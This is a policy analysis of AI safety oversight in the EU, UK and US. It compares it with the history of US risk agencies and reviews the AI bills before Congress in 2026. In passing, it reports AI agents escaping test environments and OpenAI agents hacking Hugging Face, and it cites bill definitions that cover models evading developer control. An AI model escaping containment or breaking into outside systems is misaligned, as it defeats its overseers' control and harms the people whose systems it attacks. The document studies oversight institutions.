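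Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 also have more time to comply, until August 2027, according to EUbusiness.

### On the agenda, or only on paper?

EU law has kept catastrophic risk on the AI Office's agenda. In the second half of 2026, while White House officials were restricting what the US centre could publish, the AI Office was requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to account for every model that had broken out of its test environment. The same rules would apply under a new commissioner with other priorities.

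It is harder to say whether the law has made any model safer. There is no public case in which the Office changed a release or made a company fix a flaw. The absence of penalties after four months doesn't yet show weakness, because the Commission has to gather information and hear the company before imposing a fine.

The reliance on companies' own accounts is a better reason for doubt. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three AI policy and safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for enough expertise to check claims about computing use and test results, and for officials to follow information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press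 supports their point about self-declaration.

She has also said that a company's warnings about the dangers of its own AI might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Article 92 lets her office examine a model and judge such claims, while AISI and the US centre need the developer's consent to do so.

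## What happened to earlier risk agencies when politics changed?

The duties the EU places on AI developers would survive a change of commissioner because they are law, but American history suggests that agencies created by law are less secure than legal rules. Congress has several times passed laws creating agencies to deal with dangerous technologies, but politicians later cut off the agencies' funding, left posts in them unfilled or moved them into departments with other priorities.

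The five cases below are all American. Congress created four of the bodies, and the Interior Department set up the other. Not every change was for the worse, since the government broke up two of the agencies partly to make safety oversight stricter.

| Body | Legal basis | Founding purpose | Political change | Means | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress, 1972 | Tell Congress early about the effects of new technology | A new majority wanted smaller government, 1995 | Congress stopped its funding | Another agency resumed part of it in 2002 |
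| Atomic Energy Commission, then Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Acts of Congress, 1946 and 1974 | The first promoted and policed nuclear power; the second only polices it | Distrust of the double role in the 1970s; demand for new reactors in the 2020s | A split by law; later a new mission, presidential orders and a dismissal | Regulation continues, with shorter deadlines and fewer experienced staff |
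| Minerals Management Service | Departmental decision, 1982 | Lease the seabed, collect revenue, oversee drilling safety | The Deepwater Horizon spill, 2010; a drive for more energy production from 2025 | A split by order; a partial merger by order in 2026 | Stricter safety rules, still in force |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Act of Congress, 1961 | Give presidents alternatives to the arms race | The end of the Cold War; a bargain with the Senate, 1997 | A law moved it into the State Department in 1999 | Continued, with less expertise and less access to the president |
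| White House pandemic office | Act of Congress, 2022 | Coordinate the response to major outbreaks | A new president, 2025 | Nearly all posts left empty | Divided among White House councils |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because its members depended on the president's agencies for scientific advice. OTA studied technologies and set out the options, but it did not recommend policies and could not regulate. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in just over two decades. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995.

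Critics complained that OTA was slow, that it duplicated other agencies' work and that it favoured Democrats. The argument about bias was most heated over President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused one of OTA's divisions of trying to discredit the shield, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on it "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, replied much later that the technology plainly wouldn't work as claimed, and that OTA had simply said so. An advisory body can lose political support because it is biased or because it is right about something its funders want, and people at the time may disagree about which has happened.

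Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in 1995 and looked for spending to cut. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, praised the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but argued that other agencies could do their work. Amo Houghton, another Republican, proposed a compromise that would have moved most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cut the budget by about a third. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the transfer would harm the Research Service, and it never became law. Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close down. The saving was tiny by federal standards, and the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls it "largely symbolic".

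Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA still has a legal mandate, a board structure and a pay grade for its director, but no money. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out.

After OTA closed, Congress went about seven years without an assessment office of its own, although for a short time it commissioned more studies from the National Academies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, eventually took up part of OTA's work. It published a pilot assessment of biometric technology for border control in 2002 and had completed 16 assessments by 2019, when it set up a dedicated science office.

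### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of money and power, but from 1954 the law gave it the conflicting jobs of encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. Critics argued that officials who wanted reactors built would be too lenient about their safety. Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and sent research and promotion to a separate agency, later part of the Energy Department.

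Congress tried to protect the new regulator from party politics. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). Trump was the first president to fire a commissioner since the body began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

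The recent pressure to approve reactors faster came from both parties. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Congress made this change openly and kept the agency's duty to protect public health and safety.

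President Trump went much further in May 2025, when he issued an executive order telling the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and decide on licences by fixed deadlines. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns with nuclear energy's economic and national security benefits. In June, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said Trump had given no cause and had broken the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025).

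E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reported that Energy Department officials had joined the steering board carrying out the order, and that the White House was leading the revision of the rules. The department inherited the old commission's job of promoting nuclear power, which Congress had separated from regulation in 1974, so some of the promoters were again helping to direct the regulator. A White House spokesperson said that regulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades.

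The main changes came in 2026:

- In February the NRC announced a reorganisation to speed up licensing, as Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026) reported.
- In September it proposed an overhaul of its rules for licensing and overseeing reactors, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.
- In October it allowed companies applying for commercial licences to reuse test data and analysis from reactors that the energy and defence departments had already authorised.
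- On 3 November it published strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence.
- On 17 November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of outside experts. The panel will lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to propose a new rule and get a reply within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

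Some of these changes are more modest than their critics fear. The October rule drew nearly 140 comments, and opponents such as the Union of Concerned Scientists worried that the NRC would rely on other departments' judgement. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). It also dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits of an objection before the agency had agreed to hear it (National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure*, 2026).

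The loss of staff is more worrying. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more posts. Even if the NRC reviews every application independently, the quality of those reviews depends on the staff who remain. Most of the new rules are only weeks old, so accident records can't yet show whether reactors have become less safe.

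### Offshore drilling

The break-up of the Minerals Management Service is the best example of a reorganisation that went with better risk control. The Interior Department created the service in 1982 to lease the seabed to energy companies, collect the revenue and regulate drilling. By 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and taken drugs and had sex with employees of the companies they regulated (Associated Press, 2026).

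In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The head of the Minerals Management Service resigned the next month. By the end of 2011 the Obama administration had divided the agency's functions among three bodies, one for leasing, one for safety and one for revenue.

Stricter rules followed. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* lists tougher well-control requirements, compulsory safety management systems, stronger standards for blowout preventers (the devices that seal a well in an emergency), more inspection capacity, and independent checks. The department had no motive to exaggerate the benefits of the three-way split, because this order, dated 10 July 2026, reverses part of it. But the order gives no accident figures, and a disaster on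 this scale would probably have led to tougher rules even without a reorganisation, so the split deserves only some of the credit.

Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, used the order to merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. He argued that companies' operating failures had caused the disaster, and that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said that people had discussed reunification ever since the split and that the oil industry was not behind it. Burgum left the revenue office separate, so inspectors still have no part in collecting drilling revenue.

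Even so, Burgum recombined safety enforcement and lease sales, which reviews after the spill had recommended keeping apart. An independent commission appointed by Obama had called for the separation, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. Juliette Kayyem, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security during the spill, said that in a combined agency the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm". Burgum's order gives her worry some support, because one of its stated aims is to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Two days before he signed it, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office.

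Burgum kept all the safety regulations and told the new agency's director to expand inspections and report on them within a year. The separation of the bureaus was easier to undo than the regulations because it rested on an earlier interior secretary's orders, which his successor could reverse with a signature. To weaken the safety regulations, the department would normally have to publish a proposal and answer public comments.

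### The arms control agency

President Kennedy deliberately kept the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency out of the State Department when it began in 1961. He thought the department's diplomats cared more about relations with particular countries than about alternatives to the arms race, according to the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper*. The agency reported to both the president and the secretary of state. It pushed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty through although the State Department often had reservations, and it led the team that negotiated the first major limits on American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

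The agency was in decline long before it closed. Its directors under Reagan opposed arms control as often as they supported it. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* found that other parts of government had caught up with its expertise in most areas, and that the most influential advisers on arms control worked at the State Department. The Clinton administration then left senior posts unfilled and excluded the agency from key meetings.

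In 1997 Clinton agreed to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as one of his concessions to win Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*, written at the time. Senator Jesse Helms, a longtime critic of both the agency and the Office of Technology Assessment, took the credit, but two of Clinton's own secretaries of state had also wanted to absorb the agency. Its 250 employees joined the State Department on 1 April 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999).

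The trade may have been reasonable. John Holum, the agency's last director, later credited the convention with making it much simpler to remove Syria's chemical weapons, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*. He had also won good terms for the merger. The official in charge of arms control could take disagreements with the secretary of state to the president, and technical experts would keep their jobs and career prospects.

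Neither promise lasted. John Bolton, who took over the arms control post under George W. Bush, disliked formal treaties and, by Holum's account, neglected the offices that worked on them. In 2005 and 2006 the department merged the bureaus for arms control and non-proliferation. GAO's *Key Transformation Practices Could Have Helped in Restructuring Arms Control* (2009) concluded that the department could not show that the merger had achieved its aims, partly because it had never defined them clearly. The merger was meant to make management less top-heavy, but the number of higher-ranking employees rose from 91 to 100.

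The government also lost expertise. A Senate hearing in 2008 gave a "troubling picture" of lost technical knowledge and institutional memory, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). *Organizing for Arms Control* (Ratz, 2013) argued that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decisions. The department had already reorganised this work four times when Marco Rubio proposed putting the remaining two bureaus under a single assistant secretary in 2025, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). That July it laid off a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who managed programmes worth more than $50 million, according to the adviser's account in The Foreign Service Journal (2025).

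Holum and the Arms Control Association had reasons to regret the agency's end, but GAO, which had no such stake, also found serious faults in what came after. The merger's effect on what the United States did is harder to show. Holum's best example is the nuclear agreement with India that Bush's officials negotiated between 2005 and 2007. Non-proliferation experts at State opposed it, lost the argument inside the department and had no way to take it higher. Holum admits that the agreement would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway, though he thinks their intervention might have won better terms. The merged department also negotiated New START, a major nuclear treaty with Russia, under President Obama.

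### The pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022, after the government's mistakes over Covid-19. Its staff held regular meetings between agencies, organised the response to bird flu and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks. It had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, or about 20, according to Goodman's CNN report, *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*.

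All the staff of the White House pandemic preparedness office left after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and he didn't replace them. NOTUS reported that he appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead the office, but Think Global Health said it had no director in the first six months. Parker resigned in July 2025, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*, and the office then stood empty for about a year. In early July 2026, Sara Brenner, an official on loan from the health department, took it over as its only employee.

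A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three of the president's councils were handling preparedness together. The playbook went to the National Security Council. Presidents have wide freedom to organise their staff. Former officials said the government was still badly prepared, but it is hard to prove that a full office would have handled the measles and Ebola outbreaks of the period better.

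Judging the administration by its own aims is more useful. In 2025 Trump suspended some "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and gave his science office up to 180 days to publish new guidelines. The guidelines had not appeared a year later. One former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible, and said the government couldn't make long-term policy across agencies without staff to coordinate it.

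### How agencies lose their purpose

| Mechanism | How it works | Decisive in | Also present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defunding | The legislature stops the money, and may leave the law in place | OTA | No other case, though the NRC faces a proposed cut |
| Absorption | A larger organisation with other priorities takes over the staff or duties | Arms control agency | Pandemic office, whose duties passed to White House councils; the offshore safety bureau, 2026 |
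| Vacancy | Those in charge leave posts empty | Pandemic office | Arms control agency before its merger; OTA's board, to which the House appointed nobody in 1995; senior NRC posts |
| Rewritten mission | Legislators or a president give the body new goals | NRC | No other case |
| Dual mandate | One body must promote an activity and police it | Atomic Energy Commission; Minerals Management Service | The merged offshore agency |
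| Change of leaders | A president appoints people who oppose the work, or dismisses commissioners | No case alone | Arms control agency and its successor bureaus; NRC |

Leaving posts vacant is the most common mechanism, found in four of the five cases. It is also the easiest to use, because it requires no law or published decision, and a temporary gap looks much like a permanent one for the first few months. The NRC is the weakest of the four examples. Ten of its director-level posts lacked a permanent holder in January 2026, but it was about to reorganise and may have been waiting to fill them.

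Dual mandates appear in two cases, or three counting the State Department's practice of letting one official both negotiate a treaty and judge whether other countries' compliance can be verified. Unlike the other mechanisms, they usually date from an agency's founding, and the damage may not be obvious until something goes wrong. Congress and the Obama administration dealt with them by separating the two jobs, but Burgum has since partly reversed one separation and Trump has weakened the other.

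Defunding ended only one of the five bodies. Congress abolished two others, the Atomic Energy Commission and the arms control agency, and gave their work to other parts of government. The mechanisms also reinforced each other. Clinton had left posts at the arms control agency unfilled, so by 1997 it had little influence and was easy to give up.

The five agencies were chosen because politics changed them, so these counts don't show how often such things happen to agencies in general. A fair estimate would need a list of all comparable bodies, including those that carried on quietly for decades and those outside the United States, where a government that controls its parliament can change a law more easily than an American president can.

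The sample leaves out agencies that survived, such as the Congressional Budget Office. Congress created it two years after OTA, and many people saw both as part of the same effort to depend less on President Nixon, according to Peter Blair's history of OTA, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The Republicans who closed OTA in 1995 kept the budget office. One likely reason is that Congress constantly needs cost estimates for its bills but can pass a law about a technology without an assessment of that technology.

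## Does the lack of a founding law explain the changes?

The lack of a founding law explains how easily ministers changed the British and American institutes, but not why they wanted to or why their choices differed so much. Peter Kyle renamed AISI in a speech, and Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute in a press statement. Neither needed a legislature's approval, because no law had established the institutes.

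People who want a law for the US centre argue that if one president can create a body by decision, the next can rename it, give it other tasks or leave its top post empty in the same way. With statutory authorization, meaning a law that creates a body and fixes its duties, a president would have to win a vote in Congress first. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind most of the bills below, argued for a law on grounds of continuity. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he thought it "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency".

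The lack of a founding law almost certainly made it easier for ministers to change the institutes. There is much weaker evidence that a law would have kept them on their original course.

### A budget without a law

Congress funds the US centre and created NIST, which houses it. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the centre itself has never been formally authorized in law. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* accordingly presents the 2025 change as the secretary's own plan, made "under the direction of President Trump".

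Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported the same amount for each of the previous two years, so the renaming did not change the centre's funding. Unlike the centre, the Office of Technology Assessment has a founding law, but it has had no funding since 1995. Congress has to renew the centre's appropriation every year, and the appropriation does little to settle which risks the centre should study.

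AISI also depends on ministers' decisions. No Act of Parliament created it or lists its duties, so Andy Burnham could move it to the Cabinet Office within weeks of becoming prime minister.

### What Congress has tried to write down

Members of Congress have been trying since 2024 to pass a founding law for the US centre. Two of the main proposals would put duties on developers without creating a new testing body.

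| Bill | Who would examine models | Emphasis | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, Senate, April 2024 | An AI Safety Institute | Voluntary standards and testing | Lapsed |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497, September 2024 | A new centre on AI | "Robustness, resilience, and safety" | Passed committee, then lapsed |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | The US centre and licensed private auditors | Catastrophic risk, and faster adoption of AI | Sponsors split it into 11 bills |
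| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, June 2026 | A Center for AI Security and Innovation | National and economic security | Passed committee; no House vote by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Private auditors | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The National Security Agency | Cyberattacks and weapons | In committee |

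The U.S. Senate's *Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) would have established an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" in law. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) followed that September, with the stated purpose of American leadership in research, development and evaluation of the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Its endorsers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for strict rules on advanced AI. The committee approved the bill on 11 September 2024, but it went no further.

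The lack of protection affected the institute almost at once. In February 2025 its staff were among the NIST employees preparing to be fired, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Axios' sources thought that people in technical jobs, which included everyone at the institute, might be spared.

By 2026 legislators had adopted Lutnick's name for the institute. The 2024 Senate bill would have created a safety institute, but a new version, S. 3952, would create a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, used the same name in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Legislators could have tried to restore the original name by law, but members of both parties proposed writing the new one into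 law.

### The duties in H.R. 9363

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would change the name yet again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. (One line of the text, in the amended table of contents, still has the 2025 name.) The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the centre three activities:

- measuring AI risks, including risks to national and economic security
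- helping companies and government agencies exchange information about those risks
- supporting American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation

This list does not include "safety", "robustness" or "resilience". Robustness appears further down, with interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), among the subjects on which the centre would help NIST write voluntary standards.

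The director's other duties resemble what the centre already does. He or she would improve defences against attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Companies could volunteer their models for testing, in classified conditions if necessary, for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The centre would also test models from foreign adversaries and compare them with American ones. It would have no power to regulate, and no government could use information a company gave the centre to regulate that company.

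The bill that reached the House Science Committee did not list loss of control, although a general clause would have let the director take any other action needed for the three activities. Democrats then proposed amendments that filled part of the gap, and the committee accepted three by voice vote, according to its record of the meeting. George Whitesides' amendment directs the centre to evaluate trends in autonomous AI research and development, which is close to the recursive self-improvement that AISI's directors, five months later, warned Burnham about. Valerie Foushee added research on interpretability and Bill Foster added standards for AI agents. Tracking a trend is a smaller job than testing whether a model resists its operators, but no earlier remit from Lutnick had mentioned the subject.

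The committee approved the amended bill 29–0, but members could not settle the funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current sum, which Obernolte called "insufficient" for the number of duties. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially recruited technical experts.

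Others also wanted more money for the centre. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. Michael Kratsios told a hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies. For comparison, AISI's yearly budget is worth about $80 million. But an authorization only sets a ceiling or a target, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year.

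### What the bill would have prevented

One way to test the ambitious claim is to ask which changes officials could still have made if H.R. 9363 had been law since 2025.

| What happened | If H.R. 9363 had been in force |
|---|---|
| Lutnick renamed the institute | He would have needed Congress to amend the law |
| He left loss of control out of its tasks | The bill left it out too, until the committee amended it |
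| The centre had three heads in 2026 | Little difference: the bill sets a deadline for appointing the first director, but no fixed term and no deadline for replacing one |
| White House officials halted publication | Little difference: the director "may" publish evaluations, as he or she thinks appropriate |
| The White House left the centre out of its national security memorandum | Some protection: the director would have a right to join White House discussions of AI policy |
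| Funding stayed at $10 million | No guarantee of more |

A founding law would not have fully protected even the name. Trump's "super intelligence" order does not change statutes and applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The legal name would have stayed the same, but officials might still have used another in their press releases.

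The most useful provision of H.R. 9363 is probably the seat in White House discussions. Transformer argued that CAISI was not under threat but had been sidelined, because it was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The bill would also let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. A president could ignore them but could not claim that the centre lacked the authority to send them.

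The provision on publication is much weaker. It lets the director decide whether to publish, so Sean Cairncross would have had no obvious authority to order a halt. But the commerce secretary appoints the director, and a director without a fixed term has good reason to go along with the White House. A duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would have been harder to evade.

### Compulsory audits and compulsory reviews

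Three weeks before the committee's vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a far more ambitious draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would define catastrophic risk in law as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

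The draft's definition covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. Developers would have to report critical incidents, including loss of control, within 15 days of discovering them. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

The centre would have a completely different job. It would license private organisations to audit developers, review the audits, and refer suspected violations to the attorney general. Congress would provide $100 million a year, and auditors and large developers would pay fees. The director could spend the fees without waiting for an appropriation, which would give the centre some protection against the kind of defunding that closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

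The draft has its own weaknesses. The section creating the centre would expire after three years, so Congress would soon have to debate it again. Auditors would judge a model's risk acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed it, so a developer with very optimistic forecasts could justify great danger. The centre would also have to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI while overseeing the auditors. Congress ended a similar mixture of promotion and regulation at the Atomic Energy Commission. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

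The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models, the provision that drew the most opposition, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The sponsors broke the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. H.R. 9363 kept the centre but dropped its power to license auditors. The duties on developers went into the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 17 September the House science committee had approved its bills, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing.

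The American AI Security Act, a bill that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would go further than audits. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 only invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access, and rules out compulsory approval.

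The bill would be the strongest American law on testing, and it would assign the testing to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the centre's testers would have no guaranteed part in the reviews. The bill does not list loss of control as a subject. A law could therefore entrench the priority of security over safety more firmly than any commerce secretary has.

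### OpenAI's support, and the next Congress

OpenAI has consistently asked for a better-funded testing body, but it has changed its mind about mandatory rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to spend more on testing and to reject any requirement for government approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. In September, after its agents had broken into outside systems, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Its requests included testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. The company also backs the FRONTIER Act's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would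 require independent audits of AI models*. None of these statements supports a government veto like the one in Gottheimer's bill.

All these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In September Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may prefer to wait. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Democrats and Republicans have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

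The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small for them to pass most laws on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump, who has rejected guardrails on AI, stays in office until January 2029. A bill to put the centre into law has better prospects than compulsory testing, because Kratsios has called it an "important part of the larger AI agenda". But he wants the centre to concentrate on standards, and a law he supported might leave little room for testing.

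### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour party proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. In November Kyle said that the legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run directly. He renamed the institute three months later. More than two years after the manifesto, the government still had not introduced the bill.

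This bill might have done more for AISI's independence than any other proposal in either country. Burnham would have found it harder to put an arm's-length body in the same department as his plans for AI adoption. Binding agreements would also have strengthened AISI's position in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models. The companies would have had to choose between a request from Washington and a duty in British law, and it is unclear which they would have chosen.

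### The same legal basis, different results

Neither AISI nor the US centre had a founding law. AISI kept its work on loss of control through three prime ministers and two changes of name or department, while a single announcement removed the subject from the US centre's remit. The lack of a law can't explain that difference.

The other national institutes further weaken the stronger claim that the lack of a founding law explains the changes. Most of them were also set up by government decision, and there is no sign that any has changed its name.

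Having a law has not protected American agencies very well either, as the empty White House pandemic office showed.

The best case for the ambitious claim is H.R. 9497. If Congress had passed it in 2024, Lutnick would have inherited a centre with "safety" in its legal purpose. He would have had to persuade Congress to remove the word or quietly neglect the work, and Congress could have used the law to object to the neglect. That would have been a real improvement, though a smaller one than advocates of a founding law tend to suggest.

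### Why ministers wanted the changes

Ministers' motives do more to explain the changes than their legal freedom does. Possible explanations are a new government, rivalry with China, pressure from AI companies, and a real increase in cyber risk.

**Rivalry with China** explains some of the new tasks. DeepSeek released its breakthrough model in January 2025, Kyle cited the company in Munich the next month, and Lutnick told the centre to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* attributes the American change partly to worry about Chinese competition. But the rivalry does not explain why the centre stopped publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models, since those findings would have helped the American side of the argument.

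**Pressure from companies** fits the timing well. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported that OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025 that the institute focus more on national security and competitiveness. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said a "reimagined" institute could test models voluntarily and that companies should get protection from state AI laws in return. Three months after OpenAI's proposal, Lutnick made the centre industry's main contact in government and kept testing voluntary.

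The resemblance does not prove that companies influenced the administration, which already disliked regulation and was unlikely to need persuading. OpenAI had also endorsed the 2024 bill, which included "safety" in its purpose, and has since lobbied for more funding for the centre. Company pressure therefore better explains the lack of mandatory requirements than the removal of the word "safety" or the small budget.

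**Cyber risk** has grown, but the worst incidents came after the renamings. In February 2025, Kyle could cite only a rising trend in AI capabilities. In July 2026, Obernolte could cite a real attack, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as evidence that the centre's work was urgent. He called it a "loss of control". Growing cyber risk therefore explains the recent interest in more money and new laws better than it explains the 2025 remits. It has also pushed legislators back towards loss of control, one of the founders' original subjects, because the hackers were themselves AI agents out of control.

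**A new government** is the strongest explanation for the American changes. Trump rescinded the order behind the institute on his first day in office, and when Lutnick renamed the institute, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The officials who later halted publication worked for the same president. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, nevertheless saw the renaming as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That reading was reasonable in June 2025. The institute's national security work had continued through the threat of layoffs that winter, and was probably the part that a hostile administration found easiest to keep.

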